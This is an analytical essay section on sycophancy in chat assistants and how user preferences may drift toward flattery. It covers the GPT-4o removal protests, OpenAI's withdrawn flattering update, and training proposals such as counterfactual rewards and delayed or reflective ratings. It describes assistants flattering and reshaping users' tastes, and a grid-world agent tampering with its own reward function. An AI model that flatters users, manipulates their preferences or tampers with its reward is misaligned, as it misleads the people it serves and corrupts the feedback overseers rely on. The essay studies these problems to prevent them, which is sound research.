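How important attachment appears depends heavily on whose posts researchers study. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 1,332 posts from one period, or 27% of the total, expressed frustration with a version of ChatGPT, objected to GPT-4o's removal or reported lost conversations. About 30% of these posts involved therapy, companionship or other emotional use. People who post under #keep4o are probably more attached than ordinary users, since they have already declared their loyalty to the model. Even among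 them, emotion was only part of the discussion. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 15% of about 57,000 posts from the movement as accounts of users' experiences with GPT-4o, 11% as organising the protest and 10% as concerning users' rights and AI governance.

It is also unclear how much GPT-5's manner had changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes the claim that the newer ones lost their empathy. If the paper is right, people may have been reacting to a plainer style, or to being contradicted more often.

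The protesters may have been a small minority. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Altman told reporters that "a very small percentage" of people had relationships of this kind with a model, and by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With around 800 million weekly users, that could still mean about 800,000 people. The 0.1% figure also understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Many people also keep the default model even if they would prefer another.

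Vocal users also objected to more flattery in April 2025 and to less validation in August. Different people may have complained each time, or many users may dislike sudden changes to a tool they know. Neither protest is a reliable guide to what the average user wants.

Another reason for caution is that sentiment can fall sharply without the loss of a warm persona. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied 668,000 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 and found a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1. The recovery fits the idea that people wanted a warmer model, but by then OpenAI had also restored access to GPT-4o and users had had time to adjust. Posts about OpenAI's models had been growing more negative for years, from 27% negative in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. The worst reaction to any release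 was to DeepSeek's R1, when the negative share rose by 16 points amid concerns about censorship, access and reliability.

### What company data could show

Public posts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because they rarely show how long someone had used GPT-4o, what they used it for, or how they rated its answers. OpenAI could compare people with different histories of using GPT-4o and show them answers without naming the model.

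| Explanation | What the company could compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger taste for agreement | Choices between correcting and agreeing answers from an unfamiliar model, before and after months of use | Users of more agreeable versions move further towards agreement |
| Attachment to a familiar persona | Choices between GPT-4o and an unfamiliar model that is equally warm, agreeable and capable | Long-standing users prefer GPT-4o, but newcomers don't |
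| Broken routines | Repeated attempts and complaints on recurring tasks, week by week | Problems are worst for people with established tasks and fade as they adapt |
| Lost abilities | Experts' judgments of both models' work on the tasks people complained about | GPT-5 does worse on those tasks, whoever asks |
| A vocal minority | Ratings and return rates of protesters and of a random sample of users | The random sample hardly reacts to the change |

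ChatGPT's settings for warmth and enthusiasm would also be useful evidence. If people raised them further as they kept using it, that would suggest a growing taste for warmth. OpenAI would have to follow the same users over time and check separately how they respond to correction.

The companies may already have the beginnings of a better test. When Meta randomly assigned people to chatbots with different weights on hearts, it also randomly varied how much cheerfulness they saw. Meta could compare how the three groups reacted once they all returned to the same model. If people from the group with the most aggressive weighting then gave fewer hearts than the others to the same kinds of answers, their earlier chatbot had probably raised their standard for warmth. Assuming a million independent prompts per group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13%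 in the rate at which people gave hearts.

OpenAI could do the same with the people who tried its sycophantic update before release, provided that it assigned them at random and kept their later ratings. It would need to separate the ratings of answers that corrected a user's mistake from the ratings of other answers. A drop only in the ratings of corrections would be direct evidence that a flattering assistant had made people less willing to reward disagreement. A short trial might have too little effect to detect, so the most informative records would come from people who had used one version for months.

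## Which preferences an assistant should be trained on

A company that found a drop in users' preference for candid answers would still have to decide which ratings to train on. For example, a hypothetical user, Nora, spends three months discussing her plan to open a shop with an assistant that validates her. At the start, she chose a candid answer over a flattering one 62% of the time, but now she does so 45% of the time. When the developer points this out, she says she is happy with the change because she feels more confident and already gets plenty of criticism from her bank manager.

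Under the assumptions of the business-plan example, training on her earlier choices would produce an assistant that gives the candid answer 92% of the time. Training on her present choices would lower that to 27%. Both sets of choices accurately reflect what she preferred when she made them, so we can't decide which to use by measuring her preferences better.

### Keeping the earlier ratings

The developer could keep using Nora's old ratings. Changing her preferences would then not increase the assistant's reward, because her later reactions wouldn't affect it. Old ratings also stabilize the feedback loop for all raters, as reference data do in Wei and colleagues' model.

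But training on Nora's old ratings also leaves out changes in her preferences that she has good reasons for. She may have learned that the candid answers were often wrong about her trade, or that she gives up on a plan when criticism comes before encouragement.

Ratings from people who have never used a validating assistant have a similar weakness, because these people don't know what using one over time is like. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, early ratings overstated how much people would keep enjoying a warm assistant. Unexposed raters also don't know how much criticism Nora gets elsewhere. Their choices are more useful for measuring how far her preferences have shifted than for training her assistant.

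### Preferences without the assistant's influence

Another target is what Nora would prefer today if the validating assistant had never influenced her. Those preferences can still reflect whatever else she learned in those three months.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this idea a *counterfactual reward function*. In its example, an agent in a small grid world is meant to gather diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent comes by. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The counterfactual agent predicts what its reward function would have become under a fixed, safe policy, here walking to the user and staying there. Under that policy the user would have corrected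 the mistake, so the agent gathers diamonds and has no reason to touch the tiles.

For Nora, the safe policy might be three months with a plain assistant. The developer could use a randomised comparison group to estimate what she would have preferred after that. If similar people who used the plain assistant moved from 62% to 59%, the developer would train towards 59%, and the resulting assistant would give the candid answer 86% of the time. The estimate is an average, so it can't show how much of Nora's own change came from her assistant.

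A counterfactual agent may also ignore a genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the validating assistant helped Nora notice that she freezes when criticised, but the plain one would never have brought this up. The counterfactual target would discard that insight along with the effects of the flattery.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, focus on removing the incentive to change people. They call part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily specify what it should be like and deliberate attempts to change it could easily do harm. People's preferences often meet both conditions. A *path-specific objective* gives an action credit for its effects on reward, except for effects that pass through the delicate part.

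In the earlier example, a user rates flattery 0.5 points below candour for the first ten answers and 0.2 points above it after that. Over 100 answers, flattery finishes 13 points ahead, so training on the total rewards it. A path-specific objective that holds the user's preferences at their starting point scores flattery 0.5 points lower every time, so it finishes 50 points behind.

A path-specific objective removes the reward for changing Nora, but it doesn't protect her once she has changed. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short route, and the agent could push them into a river. With a path-specific objective, the agent takes the long route, but if the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short one. Similarly, an assistant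 that had shifted Nora's taste as a side effect could then serve her new taste.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested three versions of the objective in a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues proposed, reduced drift at first but eventually led to more. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, and nobody has yet shown whether that is true when the side effect is a change in users' taste for agreement.

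### What Nora wants to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes in preferences from unwelcome ones. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that preserved this dislike would not be helping.

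Their distinctions show how little Nora has told the developer. She likes that she now prefers support, but she hasn't said what she would like to prefer a year from now. She also hasn't said what she thinks of how the change happened, which Ashton and Franklin call a *preference-change preference*. She might be glad to have gained confidence but object if she learned that the company had tuned the assistant to keep her subscribed.

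The developer would learn more by asking Nora what she wanted before the three months began. If she had said she wanted to get better at taking criticism, her present contentment would conflict with an aim the assistant could not have affected. If she had wanted to stop dreading criticism and trust her own judgment more, the same ratings might be a sign of progress.

Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, which can change from one moment to the next. They concede that a recommender could first change the meta-preferences and then change the preferences with the user's apparent approval. They don't say how easy this would be, and their paper reports no trial.

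Another suggestion is to ask for consent before showing people something that may change them, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. Nobody can predict how a single reply will change a user's tastes, and a warning before every compliment would be absurd. Consent would make more sense for a setting that a user leaves on for months, but an honest warning would need evidence from long experiments on how that setting affects people.

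### Rating advice after its consequences

Nora may think differently about praise for her plan once the shop has opened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating partly reflects the user's forecast of how the advice will turn out. An assistant can make this forecast more optimistic without improving the result. In their method, a language model simulates what the user does next and what follows, and the rater sees this outcome before rating the advice. Because the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, the assistant can't get a better rating by raising false hopes.

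Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from another language model, then tested them on 200 people. Each participant needed a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about it. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

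| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, an unsuitable purchase scores −1, no purchase scores 0 and the cheapest suitable purchase scores 1. Participants' first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the more truthful one. The effect on sycophancy in general was much smaller. On a benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised this to 0.700, and training on later ratings lowered it to 0.667.

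If Nora's shop fails because of the flaw in her plan, she may well lower her rating of the praise. That would correct a false belief about the plan, but not necessarily reverse a change in her taste. Liang and colleagues assume in their theory that a person's preferences stay fixed and only their predictions can be wrong. Nora could accept that the praise was mistaken and still prefer it, because it gave her the courage to try. Many conversations also have no later outcome that could show whether the assistant's answer was right, such as one about whether Nora was right to feel hurt by something her sister said.

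Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings of real conversations. Their browser extension prompted people to rate a chatbot's answer on a practical topic, such as travel or shopping, and to rate it again when a related email arrived. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed.

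The fall in trust was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested five measures. With five independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 21% of the time. Being asked to rate answers also affected people. One participant became more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them and decided to take its praise less seriously. Delayed ratings may therefore be better partly because the questions make people think.

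*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a much narrower form of hindsight, taken from the user's next message. This works well if a user complains that they asked for a yes or no and got a paragraph. But if a user replies to fair criticism with "that was harsh", the same method could teach the assistant to avoid it.

### Approval after reflection

*Reflective endorsement* is approval that a person gives, or would give, after informed consideration. Nora approves of her new taste, but she may not know that her assistant agreed with almost everything she proposed.

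*Constructive Alignment* uses reflective endorsement to limit what a system may do. It judges the whole history of an interaction by the preferences the person holds at the end, and rules out histories that leave the person wishing for a readily available alternative. This test would catch changes that people come to regret, but it would miss a change that also alters what they regret. Nora's history would pass because she is content, even if the assistant made her so.

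Researchers have tested ways to help people form more considered judgments. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), 21 people judged whether a simulated farm robot was behaving respectfully, and 9 others decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. A language model guessed which features each person was relying on and suggested others to consider. The person explained why these features did or didn't matter, and a language model used the conversation to predict their later judgments. Its predictions were 9 to 12% more accurate than those of a similar system that skipped the reflective dialogue.

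All the participants judged the test cases after their reflective conversation, so the study shows that such a conversation helps a system predict what people will decide, but not that it improves their decisions. Proposals for larger-scale reflection have even less evidence. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) discusses "AI reflectors" that would help citizens form well-considered political judgments, and says that their effect on people's thinking needs much more testing.

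A stricter check could start by having Nora use a plain assistant for a month. An interviewer from outside the company would then show her some of her old conversations, point out which claims had proved wrong, and ask her to make the best case for and against her new taste. A few weeks later, she would choose between candid and flattering answers again. If she still preferred flattery, the developer would have a much better reason to respect that preference.

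Interviews like this cost far more than collecting clicks, but a developer could interview a sample of users and use the results to adjust other people's ratings. Suppose reflection led people like Nora to choose the candid answer 55% of the time instead of 45%. The developer could then add 0.4 to the candid answer's score for similar users. In the business-plan example, this would raise the trained assistant's share of candid answers from 27% to 73%.

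### If the assistant has shaped the reflection too

The main objection to all these methods is that the assistant may have changed how Nora reflects. After three months, she may have different ideas about what counts as a good reason for wanting support. If the same assistant also leads the reflection, it can influence which reasons she considers. Asking her whether she approves of the way she reflects doesn't solve this, because the assistant could have influenced that answer too.

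One reply is to judge a preference by how it came about, whatever the person now thinks of it. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*, meaning that they adjust to what is available through a process the person doesn't notice or control. He contrasts this with *character planning*, in which people deliberately reshape what they want. Both can lead to the same preference, so telling them apart requires knowing how the preference formed.

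Nora's case only partly fits. She didn't choose to change, but she didn't have to settle either, since she could have found a more candid assistant at any time. Elster argues that if people are free both to do what they want and not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the want. By this standard, Nora's preference isn't sour grapes, although she may have acquired it without noticing.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes conditions on the process that a developer could try to check. Besides capping influence, it requires that a system not increase factual errors in the beliefs people's preferences depend on. The paper also favours keeping people's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

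For Nora, the developer could search the logs for false praise, such as approval of sales forecasts that couldn't be right. It could also check whether the assistant had discouraged her from asking anyone else, and whether training had rewarded it for bringing her back. If she came to prefer agreement because the assistant had convinced her that her plans were nearly always sound, the change would fail this test even though she is happy with it. The developer wouldn't need to rely on Nora's own judgment, which the assistant may have altered.

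But a fair process can still have a bad result. An assistant that made only true, encouraging remarks might leave Nora unable to bear criticism. Someone also has to decide which influences are fair, since parents, teachers and friends shape people's tastes too, often without asking them.

Philosophers since Elster have disagreed about how much the history of a preference matters. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum argues that people can become satisfied with deprivation, so a just society needs a standard that doesn't depend on their satisfaction. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that preferences formed this way can still give people good reasons to act, provided they would endorse them on reflection. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader is most concerned about preferences that conflict with a person's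 basic flourishing and would probably change under better conditions. She also warns outsiders against treating people who have them as unable to choose for themselves.

On Khader's view, the developer should worry less about a general taste for encouragement than about one that kept Nora from hearing that she was ill or about to lose her savings. The developer should also work out with Nora how the change has affected her life, instead of deciding from the ratings alone.

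Nora's earlier preferences may have been adaptive too. *Constructive Alignment* draws on feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want, including how readily they stand up for themselves. It therefore warns that preferences formed without the system's influence are not always a good standard. If Nora used to accept harsh criticism because people had always told her that her work was poor, three months of support may have helped her recover from an older distortion.

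### Standards that don't depend on preferences

The developer could also train the assistant to meet a standard of good work other than what raters prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideals appropriate to the role of an assistant. The developer would then treat raters' choices as evidence about those ideals rather than as the training target. The paper points out that paid annotators often work this way already. For example, they judge whether an answer is harmless rather than whether they would enjoy receiving it.

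Under this approach, Nora's ratings would resemble a patient's ratings of a doctor. They show whether the patient felt heard, but the doctor shouldn't change a diagnosis to improve them. The standard also depends on the role. Someone reviewing Nora's business plan should point out its flaw, while someone comforting her after a bad day might reasonably wait until the next day to mention it.

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose letting users choose the assistant's role: a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. They argue that companies should offer at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. Users would have to switch it on, and the assistant would briefly explain any pushback.

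One proposal is to measure well-being by asking users follow-up questions days or weeks later, for example about regret or progress towards a goal. Since such data are scarce, a model could also score every turn on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether a reply helps the user see someone else's perspective. Researchers would first have to show that these signals predict later outcomes. They could also train a model to predict from the early part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out. Comparing whole conversations by how they ended would take the most resources.

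Looking at an assistant's answers over a longer period can reveal harm that isn't visible in any single answer. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks whether someone is romantically interested in them. Telling the user once not to overthink it may be good advice, but repeating it every few days for weeks could lead them to put off looking honestly at the situation.

Nora might never switch the mode on. If the validating assistant has made Nora less willing to be challenged, it has also made her less likely to choose a coach. Asking everyone to choose a mode before they start, and again at intervals, would help. Well-being questionnaires have a related weakness, because an assistant that makes Nora feel confident may raise her score even if her plan is getting worse. It would be harder for the assistant to inflate measures of outcomes, such as whether she met her own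 goals.

### When a changed rating is an error

Whether Nora's new ratings are mistaken depends on why the developer collects ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to assess, provide evidence, or exercise authority over how the system should behave. The table applies these roles to Nora and divides evidence into two kinds, as Coyne does.

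| Nora's role as a rater | Is her changed rating an error? | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Yes, if they would still choose the candid answer | Overrule it |
| Evidence about a fact, such as whether the plan has a flaw | Yes, if her judgment has become less accurate | Rely more on raters with business experience |
| Evidence about what the public wants | No, if it accurately reflects her current view | Survey a representative sample and preserve disagreements |
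| Authority, as a member of a representative group | No, because her vote doesn't have to match an outside standard | Count it, as the company has agreed to do |

Two past projects would have treated a rater like Nora in different ways. Coyne notes that for InstructGPT, an early RLHF project, OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They selected raters using agreement with their own judgments, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, so a rater who had come to favour flattery could have failed the check. For its early work on helpful and harmless assistants, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what those words meant and did not screen them for agreement, so the same change in taste could have entered the data.

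Unclear instructions make the problem worse, because if a company asks only which answer is more helpful, some raters will apply what they think is company policy and others will report their own taste. Coyne leaves open whether this confusion partly explains sycophancy.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and choosing what role raters play in each. Whether Nora's plan has a flaw is a question of fact, so he would treat raters' answers as evidence and take their expertise into account. Tone has no correct answer, so he would mostly leave it to the company, perhaps informed by what customers like. Separate questions would also show what Nora has come to dislike. If she still recognises the flaw but wants to hear about it more gently, the developer can train the assistant to be gentler without training it to hide flaws. The company would still have to decide how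 much each question counts, as it already does implicitly when it asks for a single overall preference.

### The case for respecting Nora's taste

Wanting support can be reasonable. Nora may know that she already doubts herself too much, and that another list of weaknesses would make her give up on a plan worth trying. Many of the Reddit users who valued ChatGPT's affirmation described trauma or isolation. A developer that overrides such people's preferences for their own good is claiming to understand their lives better than they do, usually from a few conversations. The charge of paternalism is strongest when the only harm the developer can point to is a change in the person's ratings.

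In response to this objection, Anderson and colleagues would let users choose how much the assistant challenges them, see the reasons for each challenge, overrule it and change their minds. They admit that some paternalism would remain, because default settings and labels also steer people. They want outsiders to audit those too.

A developer can respect Nora's wishes for her own assistant without using her ratings to train everyone else's. Suppose 30% of raters have changed as she has and the others still choose the candid answer 62% of the time. If the developer pools all the ratings, the business-plan assistant gives the candid answer about 80% of the time instead of 92%, including to people who never wanted more flattery. A personal setting would change Nora's assistant without affecting other people's. As long as she has that setting, she loses nothing if the developer leaves her ratings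 out of the shared data.

Nora's authority over her own life also doesn't extend to other people's lives. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received endorsement were less willing to repair a conflict than people who received criticism, and the other person in the conflict had no say in which kind of assistant responded. Nora can reasonably ask the assistant not to volunteer criticism, but if she asks whether her sales forecast is realistic, praise for a bad forecast doesn't answer her question.

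Support and disagreement may also conflict less than her ratings suggest. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people reading advice about dilemmas favoured an adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended a different decision from theirs. The study recorded which adviser people chose, but not whether they reconsidered their decisions. The developer could try a similar test with Nora by showing her an answer that starts from what she cares about, such as independence and not letting her staff down, and explains why her plan puts both at risk. If she prefers this to flattery, the developer can give her candid advice without overriding what she wants.

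### What companies tell their models to do

AI companies already publish standards that don't depend on users' ratings. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models not to be sycophantic. In October 2025 it added a section to the spec intended to prevent them from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or foster reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn to write it.

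Under either document, a false compliment to Nora would be a fault even if she liked it. Her reliance on the assistant is harder to judge. Anthropic's test depends on what she would endorse on reflection and, as with other reflective tests, months of validation may have changed what she would endorse.

A developer can also train an assistant by having a language model judge its answers against written principles. In Coyne's terms, the principles extend the judgment of whoever wrote them. The company usually writes them, although in one variant, Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group from outside the company chooses them. Nora's changed taste can't affect these judgments directly, but it could affect them indirectly if the judging model learned from ratings like hers, or if the people who revise the principles use agreeable assistants themselves.

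Written principles also have little effect if other training signals outweigh them. OpenAI had published its instruction against sycophancy by February 2025. In April, it released a GPT-4o update trained partly on users' clicks, which it had to withdraw for being too flattering.
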